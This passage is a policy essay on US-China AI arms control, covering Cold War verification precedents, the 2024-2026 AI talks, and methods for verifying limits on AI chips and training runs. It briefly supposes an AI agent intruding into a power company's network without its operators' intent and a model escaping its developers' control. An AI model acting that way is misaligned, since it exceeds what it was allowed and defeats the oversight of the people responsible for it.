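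Other evidence suggests that the White House did not want to find out. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, recalled Kissinger joking that Moscow was smart to propose banning something only the Americans had. Dobrynin believed that Washington had insisted on inspectors because it knew Moscow would refuse them, according to a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy.

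Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center think tank, argues in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) that verification was never the real obstacle to banning MIRVs, which let one missile strike several targets, because hard-liners in both Washington and Moscow wanted them. He also quotes William Hyland, a close associate of Kissinger, who thought the failure to ban MIRVs had damaged American security. But Hyland doubted that Nixon could have overcome the Pentagon's resistance and then persuaded Moscow.

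There is strong evidence that the United States could have monitored a test ban, but much weaker evidence that Moscow would have accepted one, mainly private remarks by officials who did not have to make the decision. Because Washington never offered a ban, nobody can now know whether Moscow would have agreed. But further American tests clearly made a ban less likely, because they widened the gap that Moscow would have had to accept and made it harder to rely on a ban without inspectors.

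### Inspections that reveal too much

Governments could have avoided many of these difficulties by letting inspectors in, but they seldom do. According to Coe and Vaynman, this is because an agreement has to make each country open enough for the other to detect cheating, but not so open that the other would rather use what it learns than keep the agreement.

Suppose a government would gain 30 from undetected cheating and lose 60 if caught. It will comply if the chance of detection is at least one in three. Satellites provide a 20% chance, and each yearly inspection adds 5 percentage points, so the agreement needs three inspections. But the other side also learns something of military value from each inspection, which raises its potential gain from breaking the agreement by 5. If the agreement is worth 20 to that side, three inspections are safe because they raise that gain by only 15. If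 each inspection instead reveals information worth 8, three would raise it by 24, which is more than the agreement is worth. Two inspections would be too few to deter cheating, so no agreement is possible.

In a 1951 estimate that Coe and Vaynman quote, the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. In 1959 Moscow did accept inspectors in Antarctica, where it had no important military secrets.

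In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, however tempting it was to cheat. With good enough monitoring, a country could respond to a violation as soon as it would have responded to the same build-up without an agreement. This assumes that the agreement has not slowed its response, but a country that had closed its programme and lost its engineers would need time to start again.

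The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the best example of governments using time to ease this problem. It abolished a class of missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could not track reliably. In talks from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. American officials later reconsidered, because Soviet inspectors could have demanded to see factories that made stealth and radar equipment.

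In late 1983 the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, for ways to monitor the gates of a missile factory. The Soviet Union made a banned missile, the SS-20, in the same plant as a permitted one, the SS-25. The two missiles had identical first stages, but their second stages differed in size. Engineers devised an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage through the missile's closed canister, so inspectors could tell which missile it was and learn little else. The two governments signed the treaty banning the SS-20 about four years after the Pentagon's request.

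The scanner would have achieved little if Soviet leaders had not changed their attitude to inspections. Mikhail Gorbachev and his political colleagues came to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide disorder in the armed forces. When the head of the general staff warned in 1986 that foreigners inspecting Soviet divisions in Europe would "see all that shame", the politicians outvoted him. Vaynman has since argued that changes of leadership and other political upheavals can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*. Negotiators cannot plan for such changes the way engineers can plan the development of a better scanner.

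### How far the comparison reaches

Like the Cold War superpowers, the United States and China are wary rivals, but that alone does not rule out an agreement. The 1963 test ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and War on the Rocks notes that arms control has been possible in both tense and calmer periods. The two cases differ more in their technology, because data centres have many civilian uses and missile silos have none.

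Aircraft in the 1920s and 1930s are a closer parallel to chips and AI than missiles are. The great powers of that period agreed to limit their battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They could not agree on limits for air forces, because factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. Inspectors might have helped, but Britain feared they would reveal how weak its defences were. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general dilemma of governments that want to restrain military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology.

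The history of MIRVs may be more useful for judging when to act. Training a powerful AI model takes many chips in a data centre, but the finished model is a set of files that someone can copy and hide. As with MIRVs, a limit on development could be easier to verify than a ban on possession. The parallel is imperfect because a training run is much harder to see from outside than a missile in flight.

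Fearon's account of enforcement is also less reassuring for AI, because he assumes that a country that discovers cheating can still punish it. In the Cold War, each side had enough weapons to retaliate even if the other secretly built several hundred more. A country that broke out of an AI agreement might gain a lasting advantage before its rival could respond. The threat of future retaliation would then deter very little, however patient both governments were.

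Cold War negotiators also had more time. They took six years to reach a partial test ban. SALT I was signed more than five years after Johnson first proposed missile talks in December 1966, and the INF Treaty took seven years from the start of talks. The missiles at issue changed slowly enough that the limits were still useful when they came. AI developers now release new generations of models within months, so an agreement that took as long to negotiate could easily limit systems that no longer mattered.

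## The US-China talks on AI safety, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, American and Chinese officials have agreed only on modest steps, most of which neither side could verify. They have not yet begun to argue over a limit on AI, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union argued for years over how many missiles each could keep.

### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety. China's statement was vaguer and listed AI alongside matters such as counter-narcotics, as the Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted.

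US and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame this mismatch for the discussion drifting from AI risks to politics and trade. The two governments' accounts fit that description. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and never held a second round.

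Biden and Xi did agree in Lima that November that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments announced it. The United States, Britain and France had already made that commitment, and in May a State Department official had publicly invited China and Russia to match it. The agreement therefore required nothing new of Washington, and Beijing could accept it without changing its plans. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the two sides negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but not the policy.

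The Lima statement also covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could personally make that decision while relying on an AI system's warning of incoming missiles.

### The gap and the Beijing announcement

Official talks then stopped for about two years. Informal contacts continued, and Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen meetings since 2023, according to Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026).

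MacCarthy and Schonander date the revival of the talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and that it would not release the model publicly. Trump and Xi met in Beijing 37 days later and agreed to resume talks. This is broadly consistent with bargaining theory, which predicts that governments settle sooner when going without an agreement becomes more dangerous. The timing is only suggestive, since the two presidents had other reasons to meet in May.

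The governments described the Beijing agreement differently. Bessent said they would "set up a protocol" on best practices to stop non-state actors from obtaining powerful models. Five days after the summit, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed that there would be a dialogue, but said the two countries should promote AI's development as well as improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). That wording left room for Beijing to complain about American export controls, as it had in Geneva.

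China also lacked the most direct protection against Mythos, which was access to the model itself. Anthropic had given about 150 organisations in 15 countries access so that they could repair their software, but none was Chinese. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a request from a Chinese think tank. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards. It later lifted the order for Fable but not for the more capable Mythos 5.

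Many Chinese commentators were suspicious of the talks. According to Asia Times (2026), some claimed that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, and they expected it to tighten its controls anyway. Thorbecke reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China.

### The incident channel

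By September, AI had become part of the trade talks. When He Lifeng and Bessent met in New York on 20 September to discuss economic issues, their teams also discussed AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

On 24 September, before meeting Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi sounded more open to safeguards in public that day, saying the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). But he proposed no specific limit, so Trump's description of the Chinese position may have been roughly right in practice.

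Two days later, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits that would meet in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that they did not explain which incidents would justify an alert or how much each side would have to disclose. By 17 November, they still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

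The governments even differed over what to call the technology. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and kept using "artificial intelligence". The White House evidently presented a polite Chinese response as an agreement, which is a reason to be careful with its account of the next summit.

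### The Shenzhen understanding

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chinese developers may not have much to share yet. Thorbecke cites Concordia AI, a research group that follows AI safety in China, which found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any model in the past year. But China's monthly output of papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026.

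After the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi wanted at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he would not allow strong regulation of the technology.

Bessent gave a more specific account on 20 November, but he described the same understanding in two ways. According to AsiaOne, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version would probably restrict nothing that either country does today, but the first would restrict the Phalanx gun on American warships, which can already fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot.

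China's published summary contains neither version. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said the technology must always remain under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's account but much less specific. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It is unclear from the summary and Bessent's reported remarks whether officials held the separate November session of the dialogue.

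### What the two sides gave up

The agreements so far have cost both governments very little.

| What they agreed | What each government gives up | How the other could check |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | An option that neither was known to want | It could not |
| A regular dialogue | Officials' time and some information | By attending |
| An incident channel | Some secrecy after an accident | Only if it learned of the accident another way |
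| Humans in major military decisions, by the American account | Perhaps some speed in a future war | It could not |

These promises can last without verification because a government has little reason to break an agreement that requires it to give up nothing. For the same reason, they are weak evidence of whether either government would accept a limit it disliked. As Fearon argued about the Cold War, governments tend to negotiate seriously only over terms they expect to be able to enforce.

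The incident channel is the most useful of the four, though mainly for accidents that could be mistaken for an attack. Suppose a Chinese AI agent breaks into an American power company's network without anyone in Beijing intending it. Suppose also that the embarrassment of admitting this would do China 5 units of harm, while American retaliation would do 40 if China said nothing and Washington mistook the intrusion for an attack. China does better by reporting the accident if it thinks the chance of that mistake is more than one in eight. It would have much less reason to report that a model had escaped its developers' control inside a Chinese laboratory, where Americans would be unlikely to notice. Yet the United States might badly want to know, because American developers could be about to make the same error.

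Governments can also report only what companies tell them. Thorbecke writes that after a cyberattack involving an OpenAI agent, the chief executive of the software company Hugging Face publicly wondered what would have happened if the attack had not been disclosed. A line between Beijing and Washington will not help if a developer hides an accident from its own government.

Existing US-China channels have sometimes failed when the two sides needed them. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel would be more dependable if technical staff used it routinely for small incidents, so that each call did not require a political decision.

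### Whether small steps lead to larger ones

The Cold War precedent is only somewhat encouraging, because the small US-Soviet agreements that preceded arms limits accompanied talks on limits, and the US-China AI talks have no limits on the agenda. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, weeks before the limited test ban and after years of negotiating over testing. In 1971, eight months before SALT I, they promised to report nuclear accidents to each other. They had been negotiating over missiles since 1969.

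A leader may also use an easy agreement to avoid a difficult one. Suppose voters give a president 10 units of credit for a treaty that limits AI and 6 for a declaration about human control. The treaty's drawbacks for him, lost advantage and domestic opposition, amount to 8 units, and the declaration has none. If the treaty were his only choice, he would gain 2 units by signing it. But once he has the declaration, the treaty would add only 4 units of credit and its drawbacks would still be 8, so he does not sign it.

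Talks between officials can change this result. If the officials agree on how to measure a dangerous capability, or learn that the other side is also worried, the cost of the treaty might drop to 3, and the president would then gain by signing it. So whether the declarations lead to a treaty depends largely on what the officials do between summits.

There isn't much sign of that work yet. By the American account, the promise of human control now covers major military operations as well as nuclear weapons, and the two governments have added a channel and a regular dialogue. These steps cover more subjects than the Lima statement, but their terms are no stricter. In ABC News's *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive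 joint action very difficult. Trump's remark earlier in September that "whoever wins with AI wins" supports her judgement.

Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful. He said the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make the relationship's stability more durable, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The first round of AI talks lacked such contacts and did not continue after the change of president in Washington. If the new dialogue continues after the next president takes office in January 2029, that will be good evidence that it is more durable.

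### The case for trading chips for safety

If neither government will accept a burdensome limit for its own sake, one might offer the other something in exchange. Washington could, for instance, let China buy better chips in return for limits on the training of dangerous models. Linking the two issues can make a deal possible when each half would fail on its own.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
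| A limit on training | +10 | −6 |
| Better chips for China | −5 | +12 |
| Both together | +5 | +6 |

In this example China would refuse the limit and the United States would refuse to sell the chips, but both would accept a deal that combined the two. Washington could also deliver the chips in monthly instalments and stop if China broke the limit. The AI talks have no comparable penalty at present.

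Chips are an awkward thing to offer in return, however, because Washington could not take them back and China could use the extra compute to break the limit. Beijing has also been keeping out most of the H200s that China could already buy, so Washington would probably have to offer something better, such as Blackwell chips. Many members of Congress want tighter controls and would attack such a deal.

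### The case for keeping AI risk out of trade

MacCarthy and Schonander reject any exchange of chips for safety commitments. They want technical experts to share methods for assessing and reducing risks, without either side making its own precautions conditional on the other's. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants much more from the talks, including some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. But he also wants to keep export controls out of the talks, and he would tighten them.

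The strongest reason to keep AI talks separate from trade talks is that a government could suspend AI talks to punish the other over something else. China broke off nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. If there were a 20% chance each year of a trade dispute serious enough to stop any talks linked to it, linked AI talks would have about a 51% chance of lasting three years. If separate talks faced a 5% annual risk, their chance would be 86%.

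Linking chip access to AI safety may also reward governments for neglecting safety. If Beijing expects to receive chips in exchange for testing its models more carefully, it has a reason to delay tests it would otherwise have required. Both governments did something similar in 2025, when they created new restrictions before the Busan summit and then offered to suspend them. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Thorbecke quotes, expects self-interest to drive each country's decisions on safety, and offering chips in return for safety measures could weaken that motive.

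Separation also limits what the dialogue can achieve, because without conditional promises it can produce only measures that each side would take alone. MacCarthy and Schonander accept this, and say the parties should not aim for a binding treaty or even shared norms. They think red lines and restrictions on releasing models might come later, once the two sides trust each other more.

The two governments should probably treat warnings and limits differently. Incident alerts and testing methods help both countries whatever happens to tariffs, so neither government should make them depend on a trade deal. A limit on compute is harder to separate from trade, because the number of chips China is allowed to buy affects what the limit would have to cover. It is also difficult to separate AI safety from trade completely while Bessent and He handle both.

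### Whether the chip rule disturbed the talks

Washington tested this separation, perhaps unintentionally, when it restricted remote access to American chips three days before the Shenzhen summit. China objected but went ahead with the meeting. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng. Xi also asked for more coordination on AI safety. Bessent said afterwards that competition between the two countries would not affect the understanding on military AI.

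The June restrictions on Claude had not stopped the talks either, and reports of a planned September round emerged in July. The AI talks have therefore continued despite two American restrictions on China's access to AI.

It was an easy test, though. Beijing would have gained little by withholding a promise that required nothing of it, and it did not want to spoil the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders it was hosting. Chinese commentators had also expected new American controls since July. A harder test will come if Washington refuses many of the licences for data centres with Chinese customers in early 2027, or if the truce lapses. If technical officials still answer each other's messages then, that will show the separation is real.

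### Agreeing early

Some analysts think the two governments should negotiate real rules sooner. In China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a runner-up in an essay contest, the student Charlie Andrade argues that AI is easier to regulate now than it will be in five years. American tariffs failed to pull companies out of China partly because governments had to deal with tens of thousands of exporters, who could reroute goods through Vietnam or Mexico. By contrast, Andrade counts only about two dozen organisations at the frontier of AI in the two countries combined, few enough for governments to summon their chief executives by name.

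Andrade would start by prohibiting AI systems from improving themselves without human approval, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, or carrying out cyberattacks on their own. Developers would test models against agreed standards before releasing them. Andrade also recommends a channel for incidents involving AI in military command systems, similar to what the governments announced in September.

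The argument about numbers is sound but incomplete, because time is already running out for an agreement to cover released models. Strong Chinese models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro are free to download, and governments cannot retrieve the copies through any agreement. An early agreement could still cover models that developers have not yet released.

The usual reply is that an agreement signed this early would be empty, because the two sides would have to leave its main terms undefined. Andrade's own proposal, for example, leaves officials to decide later what counts as self-improvement, help or autonomy. If an AI system writes changes to its successor and engineers approve them, every developer could claim that a human was in charge.

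A precise rule might not last long. Suppose the governments required outside audits for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after two years developers could match a model at that threshold with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations and avoid the audit. The governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and negotiate each change.

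Waiting for better definitions also has a downside, since neither country is slowing its AI development while officials work on the wording. The two governments could begin with procedures, which should go out of date more slowly than limits. They could decide which incidents require an alert, name the officials on duty and have engineers from both countries run the same safety test on their own models to see whether the results are comparable. Andrade notes that commercial aviation became safe in a similar order, with technical experts settling on common measurements first and governments deciding on a response later. None of these steps would require either side to give up chips or reveal a model's parameters, so a government that kept delaying them could not easily claim that the terms were too difficult.

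## How long it takes to make an AI agreement checkable

Before the United States and China could rely on a limit on AI training, each would have to know where the other's AI chips are, what they are running, and whether it has hidden any. Inspectors could start counting declared chips within about a year. Developing a way to check what the chips run would probably take two to five years, and installing the equipment might take several more. Hidden chips become a bigger problem the longer the two governments wait, because developers need fewer chips each year to train a model of a given ability.

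A government that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a forbidden training run in a declared data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, it would build a hidden one. For this reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American think tank RAND, recommends several independent methods for each verification task.

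### Counting declared chips

The simplest method uses no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe roughly these steps:

1. Each government declares its data centres and the AI chips in them.
2. Inspectors visit and check the identity numbers of a random sample of chips.
3. They install cameras and watch the gates, so that nobody can remove chips unnoticed.
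4. Owners report every later sale or move to a shared registry, and factories report every new chip.

Inspectors can check a small sample. If a company declares 100,000 chips at a site but has moved 1,000 of them elsewhere, inspectors who look for 300 of the declared chips, chosen at random, have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But inspectors can't learn from a count whether there are undeclared chips, or what the declared ones are being used for.

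Chips could also report their own location. A server with a known position sends a chip a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets its answer within ten milliseconds of asking, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, there and back being 3,000, and cannot be in Beijing. Delaying the answer can only make the chip seem further away. The weak point is the key, because anyone who extracts it can have another machine in Singapore answer instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

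### Checking what the chips run

Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. During training, the developer saves copies of the model's parameters at intervals and records the data used in between. A monitoring device takes a cryptographic fingerprint of each copy, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file but does not reveal its contents. Inspectors later pick a few intervals at random, and the developer takes the files for those intervals to a secure data centre that both governments oversee. Computers there check that the files match their fingerprints and repeat the training for those intervals, and only the verdict leaves the centre. If the results closely match the next saved copies, the record is probably genuine.

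This procedure would ease the Cold War fear that inspectors would learn too much. But no such shared data centre exists, and a developer might be able to forge records that pass the test. The developer could also leave a forbidden run out of the records.

To catch omissions, inspectors would use power meters and other sensors to compare the declared work with the total the chips could have done. A data centre with 20,000 H200s has about 43 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If inspectors can account for them only to within 5%, the operator could hide about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run above 10²⁴ operations, so the operator could hide three runs at that limit.

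A cruder method doesn't require inspectors to see the developer's code. They could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and restrict the connections between groups. Running a model for users requires little traffic outside a group, because questions and answers are mostly text. But training a model across groups requires the groups to exchange adjustments to its parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, each exchange could be two terabytes. At 100 megabytes a second, one exchange would take more than five hours, and ten thousand would take more than six years.

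But a training method that exchanged adjustments a hundredth as often would need only about three weeks to send them. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by current standards, but the restriction will probably weaken as such methods improve.

Inspectors could get more complete information from the hardware. AI chips from Nvidia and other companies already have some security features that could record what a chip has run. Neither government has much reason to trust these features, since the Americans would be relying on Huawei's chips for accurate records and the Chinese on Nvidia's. Baker and colleagues also point out that engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

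A separate device, sealed in a box with each chip, would avoid some of this difficulty. It would monitor what goes in and out and disable the chip if someone opened the box. Technicians could fit such devices to chips already in use. But engineers have less experience with boxes that can resist a government, and each side would suspect the other of building in a secret weakness.

Recording devices could also sit where a data centre connects to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to do this for a whole cluster of chips. The method could supply evidence of what a declared cluster had done, but would not help inspectors find an undeclared one.

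### Looking for hidden data centres

Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a test in which an automated method recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

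Ten thousand H100s are enough to seriously undermine an agreement. At the training speeds assumed earlier, they would reach the proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations in three days and could train the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example in about six months. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen would take about five years to reach the limit. But satellites could not detect violations of a rule that strict, so inspectors would have to trace individual chips.

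Some of the checking can already be done from public records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the remaining 4.5 million probably belong to known companies too, but Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million could be unaccounted for. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are, and Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Its researchers looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could presumably do better.

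People may be more likely than buildings to reveal a hidden project. If 200 people know about the project and each has a 1% chance of disclosing it in a given year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. With 20 people, the chance is only 18%. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, according to Baker and colleagues, but they warn that AI will reduce the number of people such projects need. Whistleblowers are therefore most useful to an agreement that starts soon.

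### Why the timetables differ

Scher and Thiergart give the fullest set of estimates. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. All the estimates below are theirs except the last, which Ansari took from an earlier study.

| Method | What it can miss | Time to develop and introduce |
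|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and counts | Undeclared chips | Under 1 year |
| Monitored gates at data centres | What the chips run | Under 2 years |
| Satellites and human intelligence | Small sites and loyal teams | Under 1 year |
| Location from signal delays | Chips with stolen keys | 2 to 4 years |
| Devices fitted beside chips | Concealed weaknesses in the device | 2 to 5 years |
| Meters built into new chips | Older chips and flawed hardware | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 years to spread |

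Scher and Thiergart say they have low confidence in most of these figures. They also assume that governments would act with the urgency the United States showed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Neither government has shown that urgency on AI so far, so the time estimates are better read as minimums.

The main studies seem to differ on how soon an agreement could start. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led report, concludes that rules on data-centre computing could not be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. The MIRI researchers think many agreements would be feasible even if governments needed them very soon. Baker and colleagues take a position in between: they think interviews and whistleblower programmes could begin at short notice, but expect cheats to get round the technical methods until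 research has advanced a good deal.

Much of this disagreement is about how intrusive inspections can be. The MIRI plan would put inspectors in the data centres from the start and switch off any chips they could not check. The Oxford paper assumes that intelligence agencies and armed forces will be using AI for secret work, so the methods must protect those secrets. A government that fears AI enough to let foreign inspectors in could have an agreement years earlier than one that refuses.

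The three studies are also not fully independent. Scher co-wrote the Oxford report, as did Miles Brundage, who also worked on the RAND paper. Where the studies agree, their agreement is therefore weaker support than it would be from three separate teams. Nobody has yet tested a full system against a determined government, so the lead times are still informed guesses.

### What waiting gains and loses

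The time before an agreement is signed makes it easier to check only if engineers spend that time building the tools inspectors will need. Suppose a device for checking compliance takes three years to develop and install, and the two governments sign an agreement at the start of 2029. Inspectors would have the device at the start of 2030 if work began in January 2027, but not until 2032 if work began at the signing.

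Meanwhile, as China's computing power grows, the same percentage error in counting misses more chips. Inspectors who missed 5% would have overlooked the equivalent of 230,000 H100s in October 2026 and would overlook 440,000 by the end of 2027, based on the Institute for Progress's estimates of China's compute. The new American rule on renting chips abroad may slow that growth, but the number would still rise.

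Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given ability. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. The table shows how long it would take for that number to fall to 10,000, which is about how many chips the smallest site that satellites reliably detect would hold.

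| Compute needed halves every | Time until 10,000 chips are enough | Chips needed after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 17 months | 130 |
| 8 months | 27 months | 1,600 |
| 14 months | 47 months | 9,300 |

At the middle rate, satellites would stop being a reliable check after a little over two years, around the earliest date the monitoring devices might be ready. The estimate used data only up to 2023, and AI now does part of the research, so the current pace could well be faster. New chips would shorten the time further because they do more work for the same power.

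This is most serious for an agreement that tries to keep a particular ability out of reach permanently. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could do so. They suggest using verification to monitor the most advanced models, which still take very large numbers of chips, while governments prepare defences against what those models can do. In a pause, however, the most advanced permitted model stays the same while compute grows. Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a cheat could then catch up with that model sooner, which shortens the response window.

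The third loss comes from China's growing chip industry. Inspectors could track most of the world's new AI chips through a handful of companies, above all TSMC, which makes almost all of the most advanced ones, but they could not track Huawei's chips that way. If Huawei met its reported plan to make 600,000 of its leading chips in 2026 and then doubled its output each year, it would make 4.2 million from 2026 through 2028.

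If China signed an agreement, inspectors could watch its chip factories too, because these are large and hard to hide. But they would have only Chinese records of the chips already made. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that once inspectors control new production, they need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins. Each year of delay makes that search larger.

The case for waiting is strongest for rules that depend on sealed devices, because governments would lose little by postponing them until the devices work. It is weakest for counting chips. Governments should start recording them now, because the records would be hard to reconstruct later.

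### What governments could build before a treaty

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that governments should build the means to halt AI development before they agree on whether to use them. A government that opposes a halt would still have reason to want some of the same tools. A national chip registry would help it find stolen or smuggled chips, and whistleblower protections would help it learn about accidents companies had concealed.

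Some of the technology already works on a small scale. The British government's AI Security Institute, the non-profit OpenMined and Anthropic have tested a system that uses security features in existing chips. Each party could inspect the code and then run it on the others' private data without seeing that data. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) thinks such systems are good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on them to keep out American or Chinese intelligence agencies. He estimates that a stronger system would take a few years.

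Developers could also start fingerprinting their training runs without waiting for a treaty, and they wouldn't have to show anyone the files. If the two governments later agreed on inspections, the fingerprints would make it much harder for a developer to invent a false history, provided that someone outside the company had stored them when they were made.

The hardest part is designing a device that both countries trust. In *Part III* of a series on such devices, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that engineers from rival countries could design one together and justify every choice to each other. If they could not cooperate that closely, each side could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. In the paper's illustration, using two processors might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. That seems a modest price for not having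 to trust the other side's manufacturer.

Factories would also need monitoring. If a factory had tampered with 1,000 devices and inspectors took apart one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one tampered device. Checking one in every 300 would raise that chance to about 96%.

American and Chinese engineers could try to break the first prototypes even if neither government has promised to limit anything. American work on inspecting missile factories likewise began years before the INF Treaty. The November dialogue would have been a good place to propose such tests, but neither government has announced any.

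### Whether export controls make checking easier

American export controls have kept many of the world's AI chips in the United States and allied countries, which reduces the number of governments an agreement has to include, as Scher and Thiergart note. The controls also give officials a reason to develop inspection methods now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends testing methods such as remote video inspections and audits of the capacity cloud companies provide to each customer. Washington could require these methods as a condition of licences under its November rule, which would give it practical experience with them in Malaysia and elsewhere. The same methods could later help check an AI agreement.

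But controls also give buyers a reason to hide chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100s have been smuggled into China, enough for 66 sites of the largest size that satellites might miss. The owners are unlikely to declare these chips if they could be punished for it, so an agreement would probably have to include an amnesty.

Controls have also pushed Chinese buyers towards Huawei's uncounted chips, and adding tracking devices to American chips could push them further. Chinese regulators were already suspicious of the H20, and a chip that Washington could locate or switch off remotely would alarm them more. Ansari expects many countries to reject remote switches for the same reason.

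For verification, the number of chips that inspectors cannot find matters more than the total. Suppose China would have 10 million chips without controls and 5 million with them, and that inspectors could not find 2% of the chips in the first case and 10% in the second. Controls would halve China's compute but raise the number of missing chips from 200,000 to 500,000. These figures are invented, but the smuggling estimate makes such a result plausible.

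Controls on chipmaking equipment probably help verification more than controls on chips do. They limit how many factories can make advanced chips, and inspectors can watch a few large factories more easily than thousands of buyers. Equipment controls also lose their value if China learns to make the equipment itself. For chips it is willing to sell, Washington would do better to ask for reliable records of where they go than to insist on devices that it alone controls, because Beijing might accept the records.

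## The proposed US-China pause on frontier AI

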